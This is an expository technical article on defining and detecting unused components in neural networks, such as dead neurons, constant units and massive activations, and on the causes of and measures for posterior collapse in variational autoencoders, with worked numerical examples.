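# Detecting unused internal capacity in large learned models

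## What it means for part of a model to be unused

A trained neural network usually contains parts that contribute little or nothing to its output. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter OPT language model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Engineers look for such parts to make a model smaller, or because idle parts can be a symptom of training that went wrong. People who oversee AI systems also look for them because a part that is idle on the test inputs may be active on others. Both groups first have to define "unused", because the word covers several properties that often don't occur together.

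### The parts of a network

A network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and passes each result through a simple curve, the activation function. Each coordinate of the layer's output is a neuron, and its value on a particular input is its activation. To set the weights, the training algorithm computes a gradient for each one, which measures how much the network's error would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. A weight whose gradient is zero gets no such adjustment.

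Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries one vector per token from the first layer to the last. This vector is the residual stream, and one fixed coordinate of it is a channel. (In an image network, a channel is one feature map, the response of a single filter across the picture.) Each transformer layer has two blocks. The attention block holds several attention heads. A head computes a weighting over the current token and the tokens before it, takes the weighted sum of their transformed vectors, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output in a form that shows what each neuron does:

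$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = g(xW_{in})W_{out} = \sum_u n_u w_u$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream vector, $g$ the activation function, $n_u$ the activation of neuron $u$, and $w_u$ its row of $W_{out}$. A neuron with activation 5 adds five times its row to the stream, and one with activation 0 adds nothing at that token. The residual stream is the only route from one component to another, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains, so a head or a neuron can affect the output only through what it adds to the stream.

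Whether a neuron can output exactly zero depends on its activation function. ReLU turns an input $z$ into $\max(0, z)$, which is exactly zero for every negative $z$. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced GELU, which is $z\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. GELU is about −0.16 at $z = -1$ and about −0.004 at $z = -3$, so it gets close to zero without reaching it. SwiGLU, from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020), computes two numbers from separate sets of incoming weights, passes one of them through $z/(1+e^{-z})$, and multiplies the results. The product is exactly zero only when one of the factors is zero. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use SwiGLU.

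Of ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU, only ReLU gives exact zeros over a whole range of inputs. In a GELU or SwiGLU network, researchers have to choose how small an activation must be to count as silent, and a threshold chosen for one function does not work well for another. For this reason, *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) replaces the single relative threshold with separate criteria for each function.

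### Four meanings, and a layer in which they disagree

A neuron, head or channel can be unused in four senses:

- *Silent*: it never activates. Its output is zero on every input, or below a stated threshold.
- *Uninformative*: its output is the same whatever the input.
- *Inconsequential*: removing it leaves the network's output unchanged.
- *Unable to learn*: its incoming weights receive no gradient, so training cannot alter how it responds.

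An invented example shows how much these can differ. A network has one number $x$ as input, five ReLU neurons, and one output $y$, the sum of the five activations, each multiplied by its neuron's outgoing weight. Inputs range from 0 to 200, but only one in a million exceeds 100. The reference data, the inputs used to measure activity, are $x$ = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Neuron | Activation | On the reference data | Outgoing weight | Silent | Uninformative | Inconsequential | Unable to learn |
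|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | max(0, −x − 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | max(0, 10) | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| C | max(0, 2x − 3) | 0, 1, 3, 5 | 0 | no | no | yes | yes, for now |
| D | max(0, x − 100) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| E | max(0, x + 4) | 5, 6, 7, 8 | −1 | no | no | no | no |

The outputs on the four inputs are 25, 24, 23 and 22. In a ReLU network, a silent unit also has the other three properties on the same data. Its output is always zero, so it does not vary and can be removed without loss, and it comes from the flat half of the ReLU curve, where the gradient is zero. The reverse does not hold, as B and C show.

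Neuron B always outputs 10, so it carries no information about $x$. It acts as a bias, adding 30 to every model output. Ranking neurons by average activation puts B first, at 10 against a layer mean of 3.75, even though its output never varies. Whether B passes the removal test depends on what replaces its output. Replacing it with zero changes the model's outputs from 25, 24, 23 and 22 to −5, −6, −7 and −8, while replacing it with its own average changes nothing. The definition of "unused" must therefore specify the kind of ablation (the replacement of a component's output by some other value).

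*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models contain a handful of residual-stream values that are enormous and nearly constant. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two fixed channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages about 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while the median magnitude in the same vectors is about 0.2. Setting four of these values to zero cut mean accuracy on five standard benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their averages left it at 68.94%.

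Only some large constants are vital. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On encyclopedia text, zeroing the constants raised perplexity from 7.26 to more than 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. They found no clear indicator of when removal is harmful, so the only way to find out is to try it.

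Neuron C is the opposite of B. It responds to the input, but its outgoing weight is zero, so nothing downstream depends on it. The error signal reaching C is multiplied by that zero weight, so C's incoming weights receive no gradient. The outgoing weight does receive one, because its gradient is the downstream error signal times C's activation. After one training step the outgoing weight is no longer zero, and C can start to learn. Neuron A can't recover this way, because its activation is zero and so its outgoing weight gets no gradient either. Some training methods put neurons into C's state on purpose. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, reset inactive neurons by drawing new incoming weights and setting the outgoing ones to zero.

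(The gradient in this test has to be the one at $z$, before the activation function. Measured after it, A would appear able to learn, since a signal does reach A's output through the outgoing weight of 2. The flat half of ReLU then multiplies that signal by zero.)

A neuron can also be active but barely able to learn. The tanh function flattens out near −1 and 1, so a neuron whose output is close to either value has a strong output but almost no gradient. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that such a neuron is saturated but clearly not dormant. A dormant neuron is one whose average activation falls below a stated fraction of its layer's average.

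Liu and colleagues ranked the neurons in a network that learns to make a simulated dog walk, once by activation and once by gradient, and the rankings disagreed. A reset rule based on activation missed neurons that had stopped receiving gradients, and it reset many that had small activations but large gradients. This is only one task, and the comparison comes from the people who propose the gradient measure. But their explanation is general. The network has layer normalisation, which rescales activations across a layer, and residual paths, which merge several contributions before anyone measures them. Both features, which transformers also have, weaken the link between the size of an activation and what the neuron does.

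### Why every verdict depends on the reference data

A and D have identical rows in the table, so no test on those four inputs, including the removal test, can tell them apart. But they differ a great deal at $x = 150$, where D outputs 50 and adds 200 to the network's output. The network returns 76 for that input, and would return −124 without D.

A larger sample is more likely to catch a neuron that rarely fires. If a neuron fires on one input in a million, a random sample of 10,000 inputs misses it 99% of the time, a sample of one million misses it 37% of the time, and a sample of three million misses it 5% of the time. If a neuron stays silent on $n$ independent inputs, we can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than about 3 in $n$. Voita and colleagues used over 20 million tokens to identify dead neurons, which would put the rate below roughly one token in seven million if tokens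 were independent. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true bound is looser. They leave open whether the neurons can never fire or respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in the sample. The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, so somebody could still deliberately choose an input that makes the neuron fire. Nor does it limit how large the neuron's effect is when it fires.

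The range of the data matters as much as the amount. *Sharing Matters* (2024) reports that, in a test of factual knowledge, fewer than 10% of the neurons that were inactive on a given example stayed inactive across all the examples. Voita and colleagues found neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text, regardless of its content. All of these neurons would appear dead in a sample of passages with their openings removed.

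Definitions also differ in the data they refer to. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) defines a neuron as inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and as dead if it becomes inactive during training and remains so. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, labels neurons as dead on a particular sample. The second approach is safer because calling a neuron dead is incomplete without naming the dataset.

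Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid sampling by computing the largest value that $z$ can take over all permitted inputs. For A that maximum is −1, at $x = 0$, so A is silent on every permitted input and can be removed. For D it is 100, so D has to stay. Their method also removes constant neurons like B, by adding the constant contribution (here 30) to the bias of the next layer. The smaller network gives exactly the same output as the original on every permitted input. They tested the method on image classifiers with two hidden layers of 25 to 100 neurons, far smaller than a language model. Networks trained without a penalty on large weights had no removable neurons. With a mild penalty, an average of 18.6 neurons out of 100 in the first layer and 11.1 in the second could be removed.

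Neuron E is the opposite of A in that it is active on every input, but the layer does use it. Because ReLU never changes its output, E is a linear element on the reference data, equal to $x + 4$. The whole layer reduces to $y = 26 - x$ on that data, and the $-x$ comes entirely from E; without E, the output would always be 30. Kutomanov sets always-on neurons aside along with dead ones because they don't distinguish inputs by switching on or off. That is reasonable for his purpose, which is to match neurons between networks by the inputs that activate them. E may still be mergeable. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) shows that in a network with a single input, one neuron can replace all the neurons that are linear over the data range.

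### Two things that are not unused parts

The weights in the table are small whole numbers, so storing each one in 32 bits uses far more space than it needs. This is as true of E, which the output depends on at every input, as it is of A. A model can store little information per parameter even when every neuron is active and affects the output. A search for idle neurons in such a model would find nothing, and the way to save space is to store the weights at lower precision.

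A skill that a model has but does not show is different from a silent component. A language model might be able to write good Welsh but never do so, because nobody asks for it or because training has taught it to decline. The same weights may also produce its English, in which case no component is silent. Researchers can look for such a skill by changing the prompts or training the model a little further, then observing its behaviour. A hidden skill and a silent component can occur together, since a neuron like D holds behaviour that the reference data never bring out, but finding one does not prove the other.

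### The order of the work

The definition of "unused" has to be chosen first, and it depends on the component. A latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a generative model is built to use as a summary of its input, is unused when it carries no information about that input, a failure called posterior collapse. A feature of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few dictionary directions, is unused when it does not activate. An attention head nearly always outputs something, so it is usually considered unused when its output has little effect on the model's predictions.

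The next step is to consider the likely causes, because a neuron that no longer receives a gradient in training calls for a different response from one that activates only on rare inputs. The investigator then measures the model on named reference data to produce a list of candidates. Replacing the candidates' outputs with a stated value tests whether they matter on that data, and a careful investigator also runs this test on data chosen to activate them. These steps are needed before judging what the idle parts mean for the model's behaviour and for the people who have to oversee it.

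## Why latent-variable models stop using their latent variables

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a generative model that describes each input with a short list of latent variables. Kingma and Welling (2013) and Rezende and colleagues (2014) introduced it, and people use it to generate and summarise data. A trained VAE often leaves some of its latent variables unused, and sometimes all of them. For the simplest kind of VAE, a short calculation shows exactly when this happens.

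### The variational autoencoder and its objective

A VAE consists of a prior, a decoder and an encoder. The prior, $p(z)$, is the distribution of the latent variables $z$ before any input is observed. It is usually a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 for each variable. The decoder is a network that turns a value of $z$ into a distribution over inputs, $p(x|z)$. For images, this is often a normal distribution centred on an image $f(z)$, with the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ at every pixel. The encoder takes an input $x$ and gives each latent variable $j$ a mean $m_j(x)$ and a variance $s_j^2(x)$. These define a normal distribution $q(z|x)$ over the values of $z$ that might have produced $x$.

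Ideally, training would maximise $\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of a training input averaged over all values of $z$. Computing that average is too expensive with a neural decoder, so training maximises a quantity that never exceeds $\log p(x)$, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

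The first term measures reconstruction. It is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original input $x$ when $z$ is drawn from the encoder's distribution. With a normal decoder, it equals the average of $-\|x-f(z)\|^2/2\sigma^2$ over these draws, plus a constant that depends only on $\sigma^2$. Doubling the noise variance $\sigma^2$ therefore halves the penalty for a given reconstruction error.

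The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is the average of $\log q(z) - \log p(z)$ over draws from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). With a standard normal prior, each latent variable contributes

$$\mathrm{KL}_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(m_j^2 + s_j^2 - \log s_j^2 - 1\big)$$

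A latent variable with mean 1 and variance 0.25 costs 0.82 nats on that input. One with mean 0 and variance 1 costs nothing.

The two sides of the inequality differ by another KL divergence, between $q(z|x)$ and the exact posterior $p(z|x)$, the distribution of $z$ that Bayes' rule gives for the current decoder. If the encoder matches the exact posterior, the ELBO equals the log-likelihood.

Posterior collapse is the state in which $m_j(x) = 0$ and $s_j^2(x) = 1$ for every input. The latent variable still takes a new random value on each draw, but that value doesn't depend on $x$. Collapse is complete if it affects every latent variable and partial if it affects only some. Trained networks rarely reach these values exactly, so researchers count a variable as collapsed when its KL divergence stays below a small cutoff on nearly all inputs.

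### The exact condition in a linear model

*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) studies a VAE with a linear decoder, $f(z) = Wz + \mu$. This model is probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical version of the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The paper shows that the best linear VAE assigns each latent variable to one of these directions, so the calculation can be done one direction at a time.

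Let the data have variance $v$ along a direction, and let the decoder multiply the corresponding latent variable by a weight $w$. The latent variable has variance 1, so it contributes variance $w^2$ to the output, and the noise contributes $\sigma^2$. The average log-likelihood of the data along this direction is

$$L(w) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log 2\pi(w^2+\sigma^2) + \frac{v}{w^2+\sigma^2}\right]$$

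and its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dw} = \frac{w\,(v - \sigma^2 - w^2)}{(w^2+\sigma^2)^2}$$

The slope is zero at $w = 0$, where the decoder ignores the latent variable. If $v > \sigma^2$, it is also zero at $w^2 = v - \sigma^2$, and it is positive at small positive weights, so training increases such a weight until $w^2$ reaches $v - \sigma^2$. If $v \le \sigma^2$, training shrinks every nonzero weight towards zero. The model therefore uses a latent variable only if the data variance along its direction exceeds the noise variance. For a latent variable in use, the exact posterior has variance $\sigma^2/v$, and the average KL divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(v/\sigma^2)$.

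In a β-VAE, the modeller multiplies the KL term by a number β. Dividing the objective by β leaves the best weights unchanged and turns the error term into $-\|x-f(z)\|^2/2\beta\sigma^2$. A β-VAE with a fixed noise variance $\sigma^2$ therefore has the same best weights as an ordinary VAE with noise variance $\beta\sigma^2$, and the condition becomes $v > \beta\sigma^2$.

Take data with variances 4, 1.5, 1.005 and 0.5 along four directions, a model with four latent variables, and a noise variance of 1.

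| Data variance | $w^2$ with β = 1 | Average KL (nats) | In use? | $w^2$ with β = 2 | Average KL (nats) | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.693 | yes | 2 | 0.347 | yes |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.203 | yes | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1.005 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | yes | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | no |

The ordinary VAE uses three latent variables and ignores one. With β = 2, the model uses only one. The third variable that the ordinary VAE uses carries so little information that it would count as collapsed under a cutoff of 0.01 nats.

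All of this assumes the noise variance is fixed. Lucas and colleagues observe that many public implementations fix it at 1. If training also adjusts the noise variance, a linear model can always escape collapse. Suppose every weight starts close to zero. The best noise variance is then the average over the four directions, about 1.75. The first direction's variance of 4 exceeds this, so its weight grows. The noise variance can then fall to the average of the other three, about 1.002, which is less than 1.5. The largest remaining variance always exceeds the average unless the remaining variances are all equal, so some direction stays above the noise until then.

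### Rival explanations

Researchers have proposed several causes of collapse in nonlinear models. The most common proposal is pressure from the KL term, which is smallest when every latent variable has collapsed. In *λ-VAE*, Demisse (2026) restates a known result that the KL term, averaged over the data, equals the mutual information between the input and the latent variables plus the mismatch between the prior and the encoder's output pooled over all inputs. Part of the KL term therefore directly penalizes the information that the latent variables carry about the input.

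Collapse can happen without the KL term. The linear calculation above uses the exact likelihood, which has no KL term, and the model still does not encode a direction whose variance is below the noise. Lucas and colleagues also proved that the ELBO of a linear VAE has no local maxima that the exact likelihood lacks. In deeper networks, they tried annealing, which raises the weight on the KL term from 0 to 1 during training, and found that the latent variables typically collapsed again once the weight reached 1.

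Keeping β low permanently helps, but with a Gaussian decoder this amounts to lowering the noise, because for any β, some noise variance and learning rate give the same updates to the network. When Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latent variables on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), 90% of the variables collapsed with the noise variance fixed at 10, 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1 and none at 0.01. On photographs of faces (CelebA), however, only 3% collapsed at a noise variance of 1 but 33% at 0.1, which the linear rule can't explain.

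Another explanation, associated with a 2016 paper by Bowman and colleagues on generating sentences, is that the decoder is too good. An autoregressive decoder predicts each word or pixel from the earlier ones, so it can fit the data well without $z$. Using $z$ then increases the KL term but barely improves the reconstruction. *The Usual Suspects?* (Dai, Wang and Wipf, 2019) points out that a model can collapse completely for this reason and still assign high probability to the data. By contrast, a model that collapses because of excessive noise or a bad local minimum fits the data poorly.

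Demisse ran a fairly direct test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A VAE with 512 latent variables left 173 of them inactive when its decoder treated pixels as independent. Replacing that decoder with an autoregressive one (PixelCNN) raised the number to 378 and improved the fit from 4.645 to 3.518 bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one colour value. A strong decoder can therefore cause latent variables to collapse, but it isn't necessary, because collapse also occurs with linear decoders.

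He et al. (2019) attributed the problem to the encoder. As Lucas et al. summarize it, the encoder lags behind the exact posterior early in training. The decoder then receives latent values that carry little information about the input and stops relying on them. If this is right, the exact posterior should still be informative when the encoder's output is not, and training the encoder more often than the decoder should prevent collapse.

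The results for that remedy are mixed. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2021), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, compared it with an ordinary VAE. The share of active latent variables rose from 0.1 to 0.4 on images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and from 0.02 to 0.5 on handwritten characters (Omniglot). On online text, it rose from 0 to 0.3 for Yahoo and from 0 to 0.2 for Yelp. Lag may well contribute to collapse, but most of the text models' latent variables remained inactive even with the remedy. Lag also cannot explain the linear case, where collapse occurs even if the encoder matches the exact posterior.

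Dai and colleagues look instead at the difficulty of training deep autoencoders. They trained plain autoencoders, which have an encoder and a decoder but no sampling or KL term, with 1 to 10 hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST. The reconstruction error on the training data first fell with depth and then rose. The same happened with convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, and networks with skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers, also got worse once they were deep enough. A deep network can represent anything that a shallower one can, so a higher training error means that the optimisation got stuck.

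A VAE reconstructs no better than the plain autoencoder with the same architecture. When training adjusts the noise variance, its best value equals the average reconstruction error, so a network that can't reduce its large errors also ends up with a large noise variance. Dai and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of VAEs, there is a finite noise variance at which ignoring every latent variable gives a lower loss than continuing to use them.

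They also prove that a very slight nonlinearity can create a local minimum with complete collapse. Their example passes the linear decoder's output through a function that sets small values to exactly zero. For some datasets, this model has a solution that reconstructs the data perfectly, but it also has a collapsed local minimum, even if training adjusts the noise. The slope that moves small weights away from zero in the linear model nearly vanishes here, because a small weight almost never gives an output large enough to pass the threshold. A ReLU neuron on the flat half of its curve stops learning for a similar reason.

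This account predicts that depth alone can cause collapse, and that even a plain autoencoder, with no KL term, will show the problem. The evidence is weaker for the last step, from bad minima to collapsed latent variables. Dai and colleagues show only a correlation, in which more encoder standard deviations move towards 1 as a face model gets deeper. The results of Lucas and colleagues also suggest that local optima play a role. On CelebA, with adjustable noise, two starting values led to nearly the same final noise variance, but 53% of the latent variables had collapsed in one case (0.096) and none in the other (0.104).

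Wang and colleagues trace posterior collapse to the model and the data. They call a latent variable non-identifiable if the likelihood of the dataset is the same for every value of that variable, and they prove that the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if this holds. The proof uses only Bayes' rule: the posterior is proportional to $p(z)\,p(x|z)$, so it equals $p(z)$ exactly when $p(x|z)$ does not depend on $z$.

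One example uses 5,000 points from two well-separated clusters. The latent variable is each point's cluster label, and the decoder is flexible enough to give each fitted cluster any shape. In one best fit, the fitted clusters match the real ones, but in another, each fitted cluster reproduces the whole dataset, so the label gives no information about the point. Both fits have the same likelihood, so choosing by likelihood alone does not favor the informative one.

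Their account predicts collapse even without an encoder. To check, they fitted probabilistic PCA with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that avoids the encoder's approximation. As they raised the noise standard deviation from 0.2 to 1.5, the posterior widened until it matched the prior. They also built a VAE with a one-to-one decoder, so different values of $z$ always give different output distributions. It used all its latent variables on Fashion-MNIST and Omniglot, 80% of them on the Yahoo text and 70% on Yelp, but needed considerably more computation.

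Excessive noise, a self-sufficient decoder and a bad local minimum can all produce the state the theorem describes, in which the likelihood no longer depends on $z$. A lagging encoder is different, because its output can match the prior while the exact posterior is still informative. Wang and colleagues state that their theory does not cover this case. Their one-to-one decoder rules out only exact collapse, so the likelihood can still be almost constant in $z$. The third latent variable in the table above has a one-to-one decoder and carries only 0.0025 nats.

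### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extend the linear condition to nonlinear networks. If the noise variance (or β times it) exceeds the largest variance of the data along any direction, no small change to a completely collapsed VAE raises the ELBO, so the collapsed state is stable. They call collapse a phase transition because the model's behaviour changes abruptly at this threshold, which anyone can compute from the data before training.

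Li and colleagues' tests agree with the prediction. The thresholds were 1 for synthetic data, 23.78 for shrunken greyscale CIFAR-10 images, and 22.15 for a convolutional β-VAE on Fashion-MNIST. In each case the KL divergence reached zero close to the predicted value, and its slope changed abruptly there. The theory concerns complete collapse. They also saw latent variables collapse one after another as the noise rose, but they leave the analysis of that sequence to future work.

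However, a stable solution may not be the best one, and the derivation assumes that the data are normally distributed. Suppose that one direction has the value 0 for 99% of inputs and ±10 for the rest. Its variance is 1, so with a noise variance of 2 the collapsed state is stable, as the criterion predicts. But ignoring a value of ±10 adds 25 nats of reconstruction error. A nonlinear decoder would do better by reserving the extreme values of a latent variable for these rare inputs. This would remove nearly all of that error, while adding about 9 nats of KL divergence on each rare input and very little on the others.

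Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, connects collapse to an older debate in psychology. In 1927 Charles Spearman published a book explaining scores on many mental tests by a single hidden factor, and a reviewer objected that many different constructed factors would fit the same scores. This is because each test has its own specific factor in addition to the shared ones, so there are always more unknowns than measurements. Peeters regards collapse as a reflection of this indeterminacy and concludes that it is inherent to deep generative models, whatever the training method. The indeterminacy disappears as the number of measured features grows without limit.

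In the linear model, if a latent variable affects $n$ pixels, each with squared weight 0.005, and the noise variance is 1, its posterior variance is $1/(1 + 0.005n)$. That is 0.995 for one pixel, almost the same as the prior variance, but only 0.17 for 1,000 pixels. The account therefore predicts that adding features makes a weak latent variable recoverable, which none of the other explanations emphasises. Adding pixels does not help when all of the latent variable's weights are zero, because those pixels contain no information about it. Peeters's assumptions exclude that case by requiring every factor to make its own contribution to the data, so the comparison fits weakly determined latent variables better than fully collapsed ones.

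In a July 2026 paper, Demisse describes how the encoder's standard deviations $s_j$ split into two groups during training, with low values for informative latent variables and values close to 1 for the others. Demisse calls this polarization and explains it by two mechanisms. The first is an imbalance between gradients. The KL term pushes $s_j$ towards 1 with a force of $1/s_j - s_j$, while the reconstruction term pushes it down because noise in $z$ makes reconstructions worse. If the reconstruction force fades faster than the KL force as $s_j$ approaches 1, the variable collapses.

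The other mechanism is loss of information in sampling. The decoder receives the encoder's mean $m_j$ with noise of size $s_j$ added, so it gets about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + \mathrm{Var}(m_j)/s_j^2)$ of information from the variable. As $s_j$ rises, this amount falls, and the model loses less by not using the variable. On this account, collapse reinforces itself, and reducing the sampling noise for individual latent variables should stop it.

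The λ-VAE reduces the noise the decoder receives by drawing $z_j = m_j + s_j^{\lambda}\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and the exponent λ is at least 1, while computing the KL term from $s_j^2$. With $s_j = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 3$, the decoder receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.51, but the KL term is computed as if it were 0.8. A formula computes a separate λ for each latent variable from a single setting, δ. Values of δ close to 1 reduce the noise most.

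| Dataset | Active latent variables, standard VAE | Active latent variables, λ-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Omniglot | 17 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 339 of 512 | 512 of 512 |
| CIFAR-10, PixelCNN decoder | 134 of 512 | 512 of 512 |
| CelebA | 985 of 1,024 | 1,024 of 1,024 |

With the PixelCNN decoder, the total sensitivity of the output to the latent variables rose from 12.1 to 75.0 on Demisse's measure, while the reported fit hardly changed (3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension). These results clearly show that the intervention makes decoders use their latent variables, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation behind it. In the idealised theory, a variable collapses when the ratio of the reconstruction force to the KL force falls below 1, but the ratio that separated active from collapsed variables on CIFAR-10 was about 0.006. Also, as δ approaches 1,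 the λ-VAE becomes a plain autoencoder, which has almost no sampling noise to hide the signal.

The reported gains in fit also call for caution. Demisse reports a negative log-likelihood on MNIST of 78.43 nats for the λ-VAE and 97.17 for the standard VAE (lower is better). But the λ-VAE's objective computes the KL term for a wider distribution than the one it samples from. With δ = 1.01, the setting used for the 78.43 result, the noise that reaches the decoder has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Demisse reports values of $s_j$ around 0.4, for which the objective leaves out roughly 1.3 nats per latent variable, or 39 nats over all 30. If the 78.43 comes from this objective, it leaves out more nats than the reported improvement of 19. Images generated from the prior on Omniglot were also worse at δ = 1.01 than at the milder setting of 1.19, which still kept 29 of 30 latent variables active.

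### When an ignored latent variable is the right answer

A modeller has to choose the number of latent variables before knowing how many the data require, so a good model will often have more than it needs. Dai and colleagues treat the collapse of these surplus variables as benign. If the data vary in only 10 directions, a linear VAE with 50 latent variables and adjustable noise uses 10 of them, and the other 40 match the prior. The fourth latent variable in the worked example is also surplus, because a noise variance of 0.5 fully accounts for the variation in its direction. By contrast, the second is unused when β = 2 even though the data have structure in its direction, which the same model captures when β = 1.

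In practice, a collapsed variable is a failure if the same model can reach a better ELBO by using it. Counting collapsed variables is not enough to show this. Lucas and colleagues trained MNIST models with adjustable noise that started at different values. Starting at 10 left 74% of the latent variables collapsed, with an ELBO of −1022. Starting at 0.001 left only 27% collapsed, but the ELBO was worse, at −1039. Starting at 1 gave the best ELBO, −1011, with 48% collapsed, so the start at 10 probably lost some useful latent variables. An engineer who suspects a failure can retrain with adjustable noise from several starting values and compare the ELBOs.

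A latent-variable model with a strong decoder, such as a PixelCNN, may assign accurate probabilities to images even if it ignores most of its latent variables. That is enough if accurate probabilities are the only aim, but the model has failed if someone plans to use $z$ as a summary of each image, and this failure can't be detected from its likelihood.

Whether a latent variable is identifiable also depends on the data, as Wang and colleagues note. The label in their two-cluster model is useful when the data contain two clusters, but when the data contain only one, both fitted clusters are the same and the label rightly carries no information. A latent variable that is unnecessary on the training set may therefore be needed to model different data.

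## How to check which latent variables are in use

A latent variable is in use when the encoder's distribution for it changes with the input and the decoder's output changes with its value. Either can happen without the other, so a thorough check starts by measuring each latent variable's KL divergence, the variation of its encoder mean, and its mutual information with the input, and then involves changing the variable's value to see whether the decoder's output changes. The encoder measurements take little compute, but only the intervention shows whether the decoder uses the variable.

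### Measuring the encoder

An engineer first runs the encoder on inputs held out from training and averages $\mathrm{KL}_j$ over these inputs for each latent variable $j$. An average close to zero means that the variable nearly matches the prior on almost all of them. A large average is harder to interpret because the variable may still carry no information about the input. This happens, for example, if the encoder gives the variable mean 1 and variance 1 on every input, which makes the KL divergence 0.5 nats.

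The active-units statistic avoids this error. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, define it as the variance of the encoder's mean across inputs,

$$A_j = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(m_j(x)\big)$$

and call a latent variable active if $A_j > 0.01$. The constant encoder scores zero. It is important to use the means here, because random draws of a collapsed variable have variance 1 and would make it look active. The statistic can also miss information, since an encoder may keep its mean fixed and change only its variance $s_j^2(x)$ with the input.

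Mutual information covers both cases. A common estimate takes one draw $z_i$ from the encoder for each of $N$ inputs and computes

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{q(z_i|x_i)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} q(z_i|x_k)}$$

The estimate compares how likely each draw is under its own input with how likely it is on average across all $N$ inputs. That average includes the draw's own input, so the ratio can't exceed $N$ and the estimate can't exceed $\log N$, which is 4.6 nats for 100 inputs and 9.2 nats for 10,000.

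The ceiling may explain an odd result in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025). Across 13 models of Fashion-MNIST, the average KL divergence ranged from 6.89 to 67.35 nats, but the estimated mutual information stayed between 3.77 and 3.99. An estimate from 64 inputs would have a ceiling of 4.16. On Omniglot, an ordinary VAE had a KL divergence of only 2.32 nats, and the estimate was 2.11, well below that ceiling.

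A higher KL divergence doesn't always mean that more latent variables are active. One Omniglot model with a KL divergence of 120.17 nats had 45% of its latent variables active, while another with 15.02 nats had 99% active. A report should give the KL divergence, the share of active units and the mutual information, along with the number of inputs used to estimate the mutual information.

### What a threshold decides

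The linear model from the previous section, with a noise variance of 1, has four latent variables, $z_1$ to $z_4$. For each one, the posterior variance and the variance of the posterior mean add up to the prior variance of 1.

| Latent variable | Data variance | Posterior variance | Average KL (nats) | Variance of posterior mean | Active at 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 4 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.75 | yes |
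| $z_2$ | 1.5 | 0.667 | 0.203 | 0.333 | yes |
| $z_3$ | 1.005 | 0.995 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | no |
| $z_4$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

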